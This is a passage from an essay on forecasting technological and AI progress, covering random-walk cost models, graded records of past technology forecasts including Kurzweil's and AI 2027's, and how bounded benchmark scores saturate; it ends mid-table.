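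The computing power used to train AI models is a rough counterpart to cumulative production. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports an average backtest error of 0.102 when predicting benchmark scores from the logarithm of that computing power, and 0.146 when predicting them from release dates. But the comparison covers all models, including small ones released the same week as large ones, which a release date can't distinguish. The advantage of using computing power may therefore be smaller among record-setting models, whose computing power has mostly risen over time.

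### Why the largest step is a poor guide

The variance formula still understates the error of a forecast based on a jump. It assumes that the forecaster would have used the latest step whatever its size, but people extrapolate a jump because it was large.

Suppose a technology resembles solar modules, becoming about 10% cheaper each year with a volatility K of 0.15 and independent, normally distributed shocks. A forecaster waits until the latest step is the biggest of the past ten, then projects it forward. The largest of ten such shocks is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the cost typically falls by about 28% in that step. At that rate, the product would be 63% cheaper in three years, but it will typically be only 26% cheaper. The forecast cost is therefore half the typical cost, although nothing about the technology has changed. The expected squared error is about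 27K², compared with 12K² for a forecaster who always uses the latest step.

A level-shift forecast based on all ten years avoids this bias. It starts from the new, lower cost, which is right because shocks in a random walk are permanent. It then applies the ten-year average rate, whose expected value doesn't depend on which year had the largest step.

Large steps are also less surprising in fields that move fast. Farmer and Lafond found that volatility rose almost in proportion to the rate of improvement: it was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly logarithmic rate. By this rule, a technology whose costs fall at a logarithmic rate of 0.05 a year has a volatility of about 0.06, and one at 0.5 has a volatility of 0.4. A step that would be extraordinary for an industrial chemical can be normal in a good year for a computer component. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relationship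 in advance. They suggested that fast progress might require taking more risk, or that it might magnify fluctuations.

### When the rate really has changed

All of this assumes that the drift stays the same. If it has changed, old data pull the estimate towards a rate that no longer applies, and adding more old data makes the estimate worse.

How much harm data from before a change in trend do to a forecast depends on the volatility. Suppose the yearly logarithmic rate of improvement doubled from 0.10 to 0.20 two years ago. A forecaster who averages the last 20 years gets 0.11, because 18 of those years came before the change. Another, who has guessed the date of the change, uses only the last two years. If the volatility is 0.15, both have a typical error of about a factor of 1.5 when forecasting three years ahead, and the 20-year average does very slightly better even though its rate is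 wrong. If the volatility is 0.05, which is common among the chemicals, the typical error is 33% for the 20-year average and 15% for the recent data. A forecaster should therefore be quicker to believe that a trend has changed when it was less volatile before.

The data for the 53 technologies include changes of trend, which Farmer and Lafond neither removed nor modelled. Older data still improved the forecasts. When they increased the number of yearly changes behind each forecast from 4 to 16, the errors fell about as much as they should if rates of improvement were constant. Too few technologies had longer records to test this properly beyond 16. Over much longer periods, rates may not be constant even for computers. Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computing improved faster than exponentially, and they suggest treating Moore's law as an approximation for spans of perhaps 50 years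 or less.

After a jump, it may be better to compare the next few results with what the old and new rates predicted than to look for the moment when the rate changed. In a guide to forecasting under instability, Rossi (2022) recommends checking how well a model has been forecasting instead of testing for breaks in its parameters. She points out that forecasts can get worse without a break, and that a break need not make them worse.

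### How much of this transfers to AI

The cost data come only from products that survived long enough to have a record. Costs can also keep halving indefinitely, while a percentage score cannot exceed 100. Farmer and Lafond did not correct for changes in quality, although a television from the end of the series is far better than one from the beginning. They thought consistent units would have improved their forecasts.

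AI prices have the same problem in a severe form. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) covers the prices of using AI models from February 2024 to October 2026. Its price index, adjusted for capability, speed and other features, fell by about 70% a year. The average price customers paid fell by only 17% a year because they kept moving to more capable models, and the posted prices of existing models did not fall. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) divides the market by price. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the middle one. These were the only tiers where prices fell faster than the two-year halving of Moore's law. Before fitting any curve, a forecaster can therefore find annual price declines from zero to about 70%, depending on the measure used.

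The 70% rate is a logarithmic rate of about 1.2 a year, faster than that of any of the 53 technologies. Among those technologies, volatility rose with speed. If that relationship held at this rate, volatility would be about 0.9, and prices in an ordinary year could easily be two and a half times higher or lower than forecast. This extrapolates well beyond the data, and an index averaged over a whole market may be steadier, but it is still a reason not to assume that a fast trend is reliable.

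Time horizons are more like the cost data because they have no fixed maximum and have grown exponentially. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR fitted an exponential to the time horizons of 12 frontier models. The fit explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and METR avoided curves with more parameters because 12 points were too few to support them. But a close fit to past data is weak evidence about how large future forecast errors will be, because a random walk with strong drift also stays close to a straight line for a while.

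*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits a trend line to the 80% time horizons of ten GPT models released between February 2019 and November 2025, and extends it to the end of 2030. If horizons follow a random walk with independent shocks, forecasting five years ahead from less than seven years of data gives an error variance about 9 times that of a single year's shock. The typical error would therefore be about three times the volatility of a single year.

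Nobody seems to have tested that assumption as of late 2026. Researchers have backtested trend lines on AI benchmarks, but nobody appears to have published a random-walk or experience-curve model of AI capabilities or prices and compared its predicted error distribution with real errors, as Farmer and Lafond did for costs. The formula's numbers for AI are therefore illustrations. The arithmetic of estimating a rate from a short period carries over to AI more safely, because it doesn't depend on the product.

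*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) provides some related evidence on how scores behave when the test changes. The study kept the models fixed and varied the age of the test material, running 19 open models on 12 sets of dated questions and predicting each model's score on the next year's material. Predictions based only on the latest year's score had an average error about a third lower than predictions based on the mean of all earlier years. In a separate test, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did better on newer news questions and worse on newer scientific citations. So when a benchmark's owners replace old questions, scores can drift in either direction without any change in the models, and the drift tends to last, like a shock in a random walk.

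Farmer and Lafond's research group has since studied growth that levels off. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, assembled 120 histories of how technologies spread, and they name AI as a field that needs such forecasts. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, showed that standard methods tend to place the ceiling of a growth curve too low, sometimes even after 30% of the curve is visible. Adoption is a different quantity from capability, but this finding is a warning to anyone who reacts to a jump by predicting a plateau, because forecasters who fit a levelling-off curve to an early trend are likely to predict the end of growth too soon.

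## Technology forecasts of the past, graded by method

Past published forecasts are free of hindsight, unlike backtests. Most of those that researchers have checked came from experts, models or scenarios, but some extended a trend, which allows a rough comparison between extrapolation and judgement.

### Forecasts for 2000 and 2020

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate the forecasts on a five-step scale. Luke Muehlhauser describes the grading in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016). A forecast passed if its average rating was at least "Okay", meaning a good prediction that had come true. About 45% passed. The experts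 gave high marks to business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and very low marks to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims on their list. Muehlhauser is inclined to read this as a prediction that 90–95% of the innovations would arrive by 2000. If that is what they meant, they were hugely overconfident. A forecaster who gave each innovation a 92% chance would have a Brier score of about 0.47, much worse than always answering 50%. But they also wrote that the book doesn't try to predict the future, so their real confidence is uncertain.

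About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Albright suggested that computers and communication were easier to forecast because their capabilities had been rising and their costs falling for years, and people could already see this in 1967.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar gap. The two US Army Research Laboratory researchers took 81 predictions about 2020 from five works published between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report and a war novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded them, giving partial credit when a technology did only some of what the forecaster had described. Full credit required a system that had passed its qualification tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally, anywhere in the world. The average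 grade was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for sensing, cyber warfare and command systems, and 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles.

Both studies sorted forecasts by field, not by method. They are only indirect evidence for extrapolation, because a forecaster can be right about computers without extrapolating a trend.

### Trends against expert opinion

The direct comparisons come from The Tauri Group, a US consultancy later called Bryce. Its analysts began with 310 forecasts, and Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) published the results in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They counted a forecast as right if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

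Only two of the nine attributes examined, the method and the time horizon (how far ahead the forecast looked), made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods were better at predicting when something would happen. Experts predicted the most events that happened at all, so they seem to have been better at judging whether something would happen.

Carie Mullins, a co-author, extended the work for the US Department of Defense in 2012. The analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Forecasts based on numerical trends again did better than those based on opinion.

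She then studied forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead for Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Muehlhauser worked. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) draws on 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, on population, the economy and energy as well as technology. She extracted 769 forecasts and could check 435, of which 35% were right under the same 30% rule. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each, and its last column covers only events that eventually happened.

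| Method | Right | Share right | Average error in the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 38 of 80 | 48% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trends | 15 of 37 | 41% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% | 5.0 years |
| Scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% | 6.7 years |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% | 10.1 years |

Trend forecasts were right three times as often as expert ones, but this comparison rests on very few documents. Nearly all the expert forecasts come from a single RAND report of 1964. The quantitative trend forecasts come from three documents. A NASA outlook for space was right 19 times out of 28, a United Nations projection of urban and rural populations 17 out of 40, and a UN agricultural forecast 2 out of 10. Without the NASA document, the trend forecasts would have been right about 37% of the time, about the same as the model forecasts. Even with it, Mullins found no statistically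 significant difference in success rate between quantitative trends and either models or qualitative trends.

The methods were also applied to different questions. The RAND experts judged whether general immunisation against bacteria and viruses would exist by 2000, while the UN's demographers extended population figures. A fair test would put the same questions to both, as some contests to predict AI scores now do. Carbone and colleagues (1983), cited by Mullins, came closer to such a test and found that quantitative forecasts became less accurate after experts reviewed and changed them.

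### Short and long horizons

The consultancy's studies differ on whether accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead. Kott and Perconti report that in the study by Fye and colleagues, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead were right, but only 14% of longer ones. In her later study, Mullins found that 34% were right at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20, and concluded that the horizon made no difference.

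But the 30% rule gets more lenient as forecasts get longer. It allows an error of three years in a ten-year forecast and nine years in a thirty-year one. To find out what guessing would achieve, Mullins assumed that an event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, the longest forecast (36 years) plus the largest error she kept (23). For a forecast t years ahead, the chance of a lucky hit is then roughly

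(1 + 2 × 0.3t) / 59

which is 12% at ten years, 22% at 20 and 32% at 30. A success rate of 34% is nearly three times what guessing would achieve at ten years, whereas 36% is barely better than guessing at 30. Accuracy therefore probably did fall with distance, and the grading rule hid it. By the same formula, the 14% in the earlier study is about what guessing would achieve at 12 years. This is only a rough correction, because many of the forecasts weren't about dates at all.

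Long-range forecasts may have done so much better in the later study partly because of how they were selected. Muehlhauser chose the documents, and his criteria, which Open Philanthropy lists, favoured careful work for a serious audience. Differences in subject matter don't explain the gap, since the later study's technology forecasts alone were right 37% of the time.

Political forecasts are easier to compare because the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts precise questions with fixed answers. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) examined how the experts' accuracy changed as they forecast further ahead. They predicted about 16% of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead, and about 13% for forecasts of mostly three to five years. The decline was smaller than Muehlhauser had expected from the common claim that expert accuracy falls towards chance within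 five years.

### Too early or too late

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too early as too late, and Mullins came to the same conclusion. In her data, events happened on average 0.6 years later than quantitative trend forecasts predicted and 6.3 years earlier than experts predicted, which would mean that the experts were too cautious.

However, an error in years can be calculated only when the event has a date. Of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's statistical analysis, 187 have no such date, mostly because the event had not happened. They include two thirds of the expert forecasts and one third of the quantitative trend forecasts. A prediction that a technology would arrive in 1985 was at least 33 years too early if the technology still didn't exist in 2018, but the average leaves it out. Some of the 187 concerned a level or a growth rate instead of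 an arrival, so they can't all count as premature. Still, the balance between early and late errors probably makes forecasters look less overoptimistic than they were.

Misreadings also exaggerate how cautious the experts were. The RAND report predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942. Mullins removed twelve forecasts with errors of more than 23 years, including five whose events had happened before the forecasts were published. The graders had probably misunderstood what the forecasters meant, since forecasters try to predict future events.

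### Why the accuracy figures can't be compared

| Study | Forecasts graded | Years ahead | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | 33 | Average rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 | Up to about 20 | Date within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 | 10 or more | Date within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
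| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–30 | Technology exists by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

The military forecasts in this table were graded by a different rule from the others, so their higher score doesn't show that military forecasters were twice as good. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that the Army would have a certain drone in 2020, and a working system appeared in 2008. The forecast gets full marks under Kott and Perconti's rule but fails under the 30% rule, which requires the drone to appear between mid-2012 and mid-2027. Kott and Perconti's own totals also varied with the criterion, since they rated 81% of the same 81 statements at least half right and 89% as pointing to a promising direction for research.

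A forecast's grade can depend as much on how the grader reads it as on the grading rule. Open Philanthropy objects that Mullins treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. One forecast from 1978 said that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was fairly close, at 58.5%, but Mullins marked the forecast wrong because the rate had already reached 55% in 1985. A small error in level becomes a large error in date when a quantity changes slowly, and the reverse is true when it grows fast. If time horizons, as METR defines them, double every four months, a one-year forecast could be wrong about the level by nearly a factor of two and still pass the 30% rule.

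Vague wording leaves even more to the grader's judgment. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no indication of how accurate they had to be. To grade such language consistently, Mullins needed a dictionary that defined "several" as four to ten and "substantial" growth as more than 30%. She treated anything called "likely" as a prediction that it would happen, so a forecaster who was 65% sure and one who was 99% sure got the same mark. Very few of the old forecasters gave probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration.

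Many forecasts also never get graded. Mullins could not check 43% of the ones she considered specific enough, and in the 2012 study the share was about half. The forecasts that could be checked may have been easier or harder than average. The grades also leave out technologies that nobody predicted, although Kott and Perconti consider failing to foresee a technology just as serious as a false prediction. This is a large gap for judging jumps, because a jump that surprised everyone leaves no wrong forecast to grade.

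Finally, forecasters can be right often by predicting easy things, such as Muehlhauser's example that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. To tell whether a good record reflects skill or easy questions, a grader needs a baseline, such as a poll taken at the time or a simple extension of the previous trend. The old exercises rarely had one, and Muehlhauser doesn't find random guessing, which Mullins used, a convincing substitute.

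### What the record says about extrapolation

Muehlhauser concluded, with good reason, that it is hard to learn much of value from past long-range forecasts, but the record gives modest support to extrapolating long trends. In all three of the consultancy's studies, forecasts from numerical trends did better than expert opinion, especially on timing. Albright, Kott and Perconti, and Fye and colleagues all found that forecasts about computing or information technology were more accurate than others. This fits Albright's explanation that steady trends make a field easier to predict, though Fye and colleagues couldn't explain the pattern from their data. No study applied both extrapolation and judgement to the same questions, so we don't know how much better extrapolation is.

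The trends in Albright's explanation had lasted for years, so his results are little evidence of how reliable it is to project a rate that has only just appeared. The studies rarely separate forecasts made soon after a jump from other forecasts. Fye and colleagues coded nine attributes, including a technology's maturity and complexity, but not whether its progress had recently sped up. Mullins's six attributes don't include this either.

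The economist John Kay argued in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that someone in 1966 who projected the historical pace of progress in new materials, transport and pharmacology would have expected far more than happened. They would have expected too little only in electronics. Kay gives no measurements, and his example concerns decades of fast progress instead of a single jump, but it shows that fast progress can slow down in most fields while speeding up in one. It also makes the 80% success rate for computers and communication less impressive. A prediction that something will exist by 2000 is right even if it arrives twenty years early, so Kahn and Wiener could have badly underestimated the pace of electronics and still scored well.

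## How forecasters grade themselves and how others grade them

Kahn and Wiener left the grading to others, but the American inventor Ray Kurzweil graded his own predictions from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Outsiders then graded them too, so the two sets of grades can be compared. Kurzweil relies heavily on extrapolation. Under his "law of accelerating returns", the price, performance and capacity of information technologies follow predictable exponential curves, and a new technology takes over whenever an old one reaches its limits. In the book, he used this idea to describe life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.

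### Kurzweil's 86%

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) judged 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. His admirers often repeat a success rate of 86%, which combines the entirely and essentially correct predictions (127 of 147).

Kurzweil mostly uses "essentially correct" for predictions that were late. He expected those 12 predictions to come true within a couple of years, and argued that he had dated them by decade, while his critics had said they would take many decades or never happen. He applies the same reasoning to his 2002 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to be taken for a human) by 2029. If a computer first passes in 2033, he accepts that he would lose the bet but would still call his prediction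 essentially correct.

Kurzweil gave himself an even higher score when he graded the same book earlier. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he rated 89 of his 108 predictions entirely correct and another 13 essentially correct, for a total of 94%. Other futurists give themselves similar marks. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, Andy Hines rated 66% of a set of forecasts from the 1990s correct and another 22% essentially correct.

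### What outsiders found

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers, recruited on Reddit and LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, rated the statements as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Each volunteer worked in a random order and stopped when they liked, which produced 531 ratings, or about three per statement. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, they compared the statements with the United States in 2011, which gave Kurzweil two extra years. But they were told to read each statement as someone in 1999 would have, and not to give him the benefit of the doubt when it was ambiguous.

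Of the first group's ratings of Kurzweil's predictions, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher, at 30% and 57%. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. He thought even 30% was far better than chance, though he had no baseline to compare it with.

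Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019, collecting 3,078 ratings from 34 volunteers. Only 24% were true or weakly true, and about half were plain "false". The volunteers were unanimous on just five statements, all of which were false and most of which concerned virtual reality.

The programmer Dan Luu, in *Futurist predictions* (2022), graded several people from Wikipedia's list of futurists. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%, while others made predictions too vague to score. Kurzweil got 4 out of 59 predictions right, or 7%. His score isn't directly comparable with the others because it is based on a Wikipedia list of predictions that spans several books and target dates from 1985 to 2019.

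| Grader | Statements | Target date | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 | 2009 | 86% | 2%, plus 12% partially correct |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 | 2019 | 24% | 65% |
| Luu | 59 | 1985–2019 | 7% | 93% |

Luu also graded nine predictions that the software engineer Steve Yegge made in 2004. The predictions scored 4.5 out of 9 as written, and between 7 and 8 if getting the direction right was enough. Yegge replied that readers discussing the review had been "a little too generous", and gave himself a lower score than Luu had. Luu thinks such self-criticism helps people forecast well. Yegge is weak evidence for that, because Luu chose him from memory as someone with a good record.

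### Where the gap comes from

Credit for late predictions explains little of the gap between the 86% Kurzweil gave himself and the 42% Armstrong's volunteers gave him. Without the 12 predictions he graded "essentially correct", his self-grade would still be 78%, and the volunteers also allowed two extra years.

The choice of statements matters more, though it can't explain the whole gap either. The same book yielded 108 predictions for 2009 in one count, 147 in another and 172 in Armstrong's. If each of Kurzweil's 127 successes still produced one true statement, and every additional statement in Armstrong's list were false, Kurzweil would score 127 out of 172, or 74%. Splitting a prediction into several statements can also raise a forecaster's score. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted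 this as two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true, which gave the prediction a score of 50% even though its interesting half failed.

Most of the gap therefore seems to come from how people read the statements. Kurzweil had predicted that most portable computers would lack keyboards, and he marked this correct by counting music players and cameras as portable computers. He cited music players worn on sleeves and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets as evidence that computers were commonly embedded in clothing and jewellery. These readings have some basis, since a music player does contain a computer. But Kurzweil chose them in 2010, when he could see which reading had come true. In 1999, the clothing prediction would have misled someone deciding whether to start a business making clothes with built-in computers.

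Predictions with several parts are similarly hard to grade. Kurzweil wrote that computers with high-resolution displays would range from the size of rings, pins and credit cards up to that of a thin book, and he graded this essentially correct. Luu marked Wikipedia's version of it wrong because only the book-sized computers existed. Luu also marked wrong Kurzweil's prediction that neural networks and genetic algorithms would be in wide use by 2019, because only neural networks were. This is a fair reading of "and", but it gives no credit for the part about neural networks, which was probably one of the book's best predictions about AI.

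Graders who follow the same instructions still disagree. For a typical statement about 2019, the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1 point on the five-point scale, compared with 1.4 if they had been spread evenly over the scale. People also disagree about how to combine the ratings. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) used Armstrong's results to argue that futurists had done reasonably well, and rated Kurzweil somewhere between mediocre and fine. Luu objected that 12% is the share of ratings that were "true", not the share of predictions that were true. When Luu averaged the ratings for each statement, only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true", while 32 rounded to "false". Luu is right about the 12%, but averaging pulls every disputed statement towards the middle. With 34 volunteers, a statement needs near-unanimous approval to round to "true", so the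 3 are better described as Kurzweil's undisputed successes.

### One record, several scores

Even when everyone agrees on how each prediction turned out, a forecaster's score depends on how much credit partly right predictions get. The State of AI Report, an annual survey that ends with predictions for the next year, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if partial hits count as misses and 67% if they count as hits.

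| Credit for partly right predictions | Ten-prediction example | State of AI Report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 / 10 = 40% | 33 / 69 = 48% |
| Half | 5.5 / 10 = 55% | 39.5 / 69 = 57% |
| Full | 7 / 10 = 70% | 46 / 69 = 67% |

The report publishes both the 48% and the 57%, so readers can choose. A forecaster could also leave out the partly right predictions, which gives 4 out of 7, or 57%, in the example. Karnofsky did something similar with predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, leaving out those that a research group had marked as ambiguous or near misses. Luu would have left out only the ambiguous ones and counted the near misses as wrong.

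Counting late successes can raise the score further. If two of the three wrong predictions in the example come true a couple of years late, a forecaster who gives full credit for partial and late successes can report 90%. This is more than twice the strict score, though both scores are based on the same facts.

### Forecasters who expected fast AI progress

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming far more capable than humans, mostly during 2027. In February 2026 its authors graded its predictions for 2025, mainly by comparing the pace of real progress with the pace in the scenario. This tests timing better than the share of predictions that came true. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months.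 One clear miss was the prediction that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, would reach 85% by mid-2025. Progress was slower.

As with Kurzweil, the headline number depends on how the graders combine results. Weighting each category of prediction equally puts the pace at 58–66%, depending on the method. Weighting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports all of these figures but prefers the lower, less flattering ones.

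The AI Futures Project later argued that the grade might be too harsh. When it wrote the scenario, it overestimated how much AI was already speeding up programmers, because METR had not yet published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. By late 2025, it put the speed-up at about the level it had assumed for early 2025. There had been real progress during the year, but the comparison showed none because the starting estimate was too high. A forecaster who overestimates a jump will likewise underestimate the progress that follows when grading the forecast.

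The forecasters published a spreadsheet of their verdicts so outsiders can check them, though no outsider seems to have published a full grade of the same predictions. They also used the result to revise their forecast. A pace of 65% would move the scenario's final acceleration to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They updated their forecasts again in November 2026.

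Their lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, has a longer record. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), published more than a year before ChatGPT, told a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026. He and the editor Clara Collier reviewed it in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), and both thought it had held up remarkably well. The story has chatbots earning enough in 2023 to pay for their training, models that write notes to themselves before answering, and useful AI assistants in 2026. Kokotajlo said he had been badly wrong about propaganda. He had expected AI-driven censorship and persuasion to split the internet into separate political camps. He had also expected new chip factories to open sooner, and AI agents to emerge from training language models on games such as Diplomacy. Companies mostly used programming, mathematics and web research instead.

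An outside grade exists for the first three years of the story. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) covers 35 predictions.

| Year | Totally correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Totally incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The evaluation's own totals for the last two columns are each off by one.) The overall score is 54%, 67% or 80%, depending on how much credit partly correct predictions get. The share that was totally correct fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as expected when each year of the story builds on the last. This is a good record for such specific predictions. However, the grader changed several scores after talking with Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so the grading was not fully independent. Scott Alexander, who also helped write *AI 2027*, judged the 2021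 story favorably too. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he called it "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed.

### Sceptics

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, gave himself seven out of seven for his predictions for 2024, which included "no massive advance", "modest" corporate adoption and "modest" profits. These words are as easy for a sceptic to interpret in his own favour as "commonly" was for Kurzweil. To his credit, Marcus asked a critic to check the score. The critic reversed each prediction and asked which version fitted the facts better, a simple way to test whether a prediction excluded anything.

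Some of Marcus's later predictions are easier to grade. In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus (2025) wrote that his seven predictions about GPT-4 from December 2022 had largely held for every model released in 2024, with one still pending. He then made 25 predictions for 2025, sorted by confidence. Among those he was highly confident in were that artificial general intelligence would not arrive that year and that no single system would solve more than four of a set of tasks he had agreed on with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Outsiders can check the second prediction by counting the tasks each system solves, whereas almost anyone could safely predict that general intelligence won't arrive within twelve months.

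Safe predictions also help explain the record of the economist Bryan Caplan, who reports winning all 23 of his settled bets. This self-grade is easy to trust because bets have precise terms and an opponent, but Luu points out that Caplan mostly bets against other people's wild claims. Betting this way rarely gives early warning of a big change. Kurzweil's few successes in Luu's review were similarly safe, such as his prediction that the world economy would not collapse by 2019.

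### When to trust a self-grade

A self-grade is most trustworthy when the forecaster has little freedom to adjust the grading once the results are in. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, another sceptic, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018, some reaching as far as 2050, and promised to review them every year. The seventh review was Brooks (2025), *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01*. A fixed list and schedule prevent a forecaster from grading only the successes or waiting for a good year. Kurzweil also deserves credit for publishing a verdict and a reason for each of his 147 predictions. Without them, readers could not have seen how much his grades depended on his definition of a computer.

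It also helps to say beforehand what would change a verdict. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outside assessment of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay predicting artificial general intelligence by 2027, lists the evidence that would reverse each of its verdicts. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. "On track" is a provisional grade, and a forecaster with many distant predictions can keep it for years.

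Probabilities help show whether a forecaster predicted well or just chose easy questions. For *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster chose five tasks that they thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. The expected number of successes is 5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5. If AI managed all ten, the forecaster would have been far too cautious, though someone who only counted successes might consider the forecast perfect. The forecaster delegated much of the scoring to AI models, which is quick but doesn't replace a human grader with no stake in the result.

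### Direction and timing

Forecasters who got the direction of change right have mostly not shown skill at timing. Yegge's score rose from 4.5 to at least 7 when Luu stopped requiring the details to be right. Kurzweil often got the rate wrong. In 2001 he wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and predicted that within ten years they would be gaining more than a year annually. Luu found that the real gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Kurzweil was right that life expectancy was rising, but he started from a rate that was too high and then expected it to speed up.

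A correct trend can also lead to a wrong prediction. In 1998, Dixon predicted that telephone lines would keep getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. He was roughly right about the price but wrong about how people would respond to it. Forecasters take the same extra step when they extrapolate a benchmark score and then predict its effect on jobs or research.

Kokotajlo's timing was better, but he said he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years". His errors went in both directions, so readers can't correct for them as they could if he had always been early or always late. He expected American restrictions on chip exports to China in 2024 and a strong Diplomacy player in 2025, but both came by 2022. New chip factories came later than he thought, and by his own account chatbots reached far more people than he expected. *AI 2027*, written with four more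 years of evidence, predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred.

Direction alone is an almost useless test of forecasts about what follows a jump. In the invented example at the start, the highest of the three forecasts was more than 400 times the lowest. But all three were above the old trend's 60 minutes, so a grader who checked only direction would pass them all.

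## What happens to trends as benchmarks saturate

Most benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so they can rise steeply in the middle of the range and level off near the top even if AI progress is steady.

### Why a bounded score bends

Suppose a benchmark has a few very easy questions, a few very hard ones and many in between. Steadily improving models will solve the easy questions first, then the large middle group in quick succession, and then the hard ones slowly. Their scores trace an S-shaped curve although their ability grew at a constant rate. The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic function:

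p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

Here p is the share of questions answered correctly and a is the model's ability relative to the benchmark's difficulty, which equals log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of the score. The slope of the logistic curve relating p to a is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a score of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. An increase in a that adds five points to a score of 50% adds fewer than two points to a score of 90% and about 0.2 points to a score of 99%.

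A forecaster can allow for saturation by extending the log-odds of a correct answer in a straight line instead of the score. If the best score rises from 50% to 75% in a year, the odds of a correct answer rise from 1 to 3, and continuing the straight line means tripling the odds every year.

| Year | Score extended in a straight line | Odds, tripling each year | Score implied by the odds |
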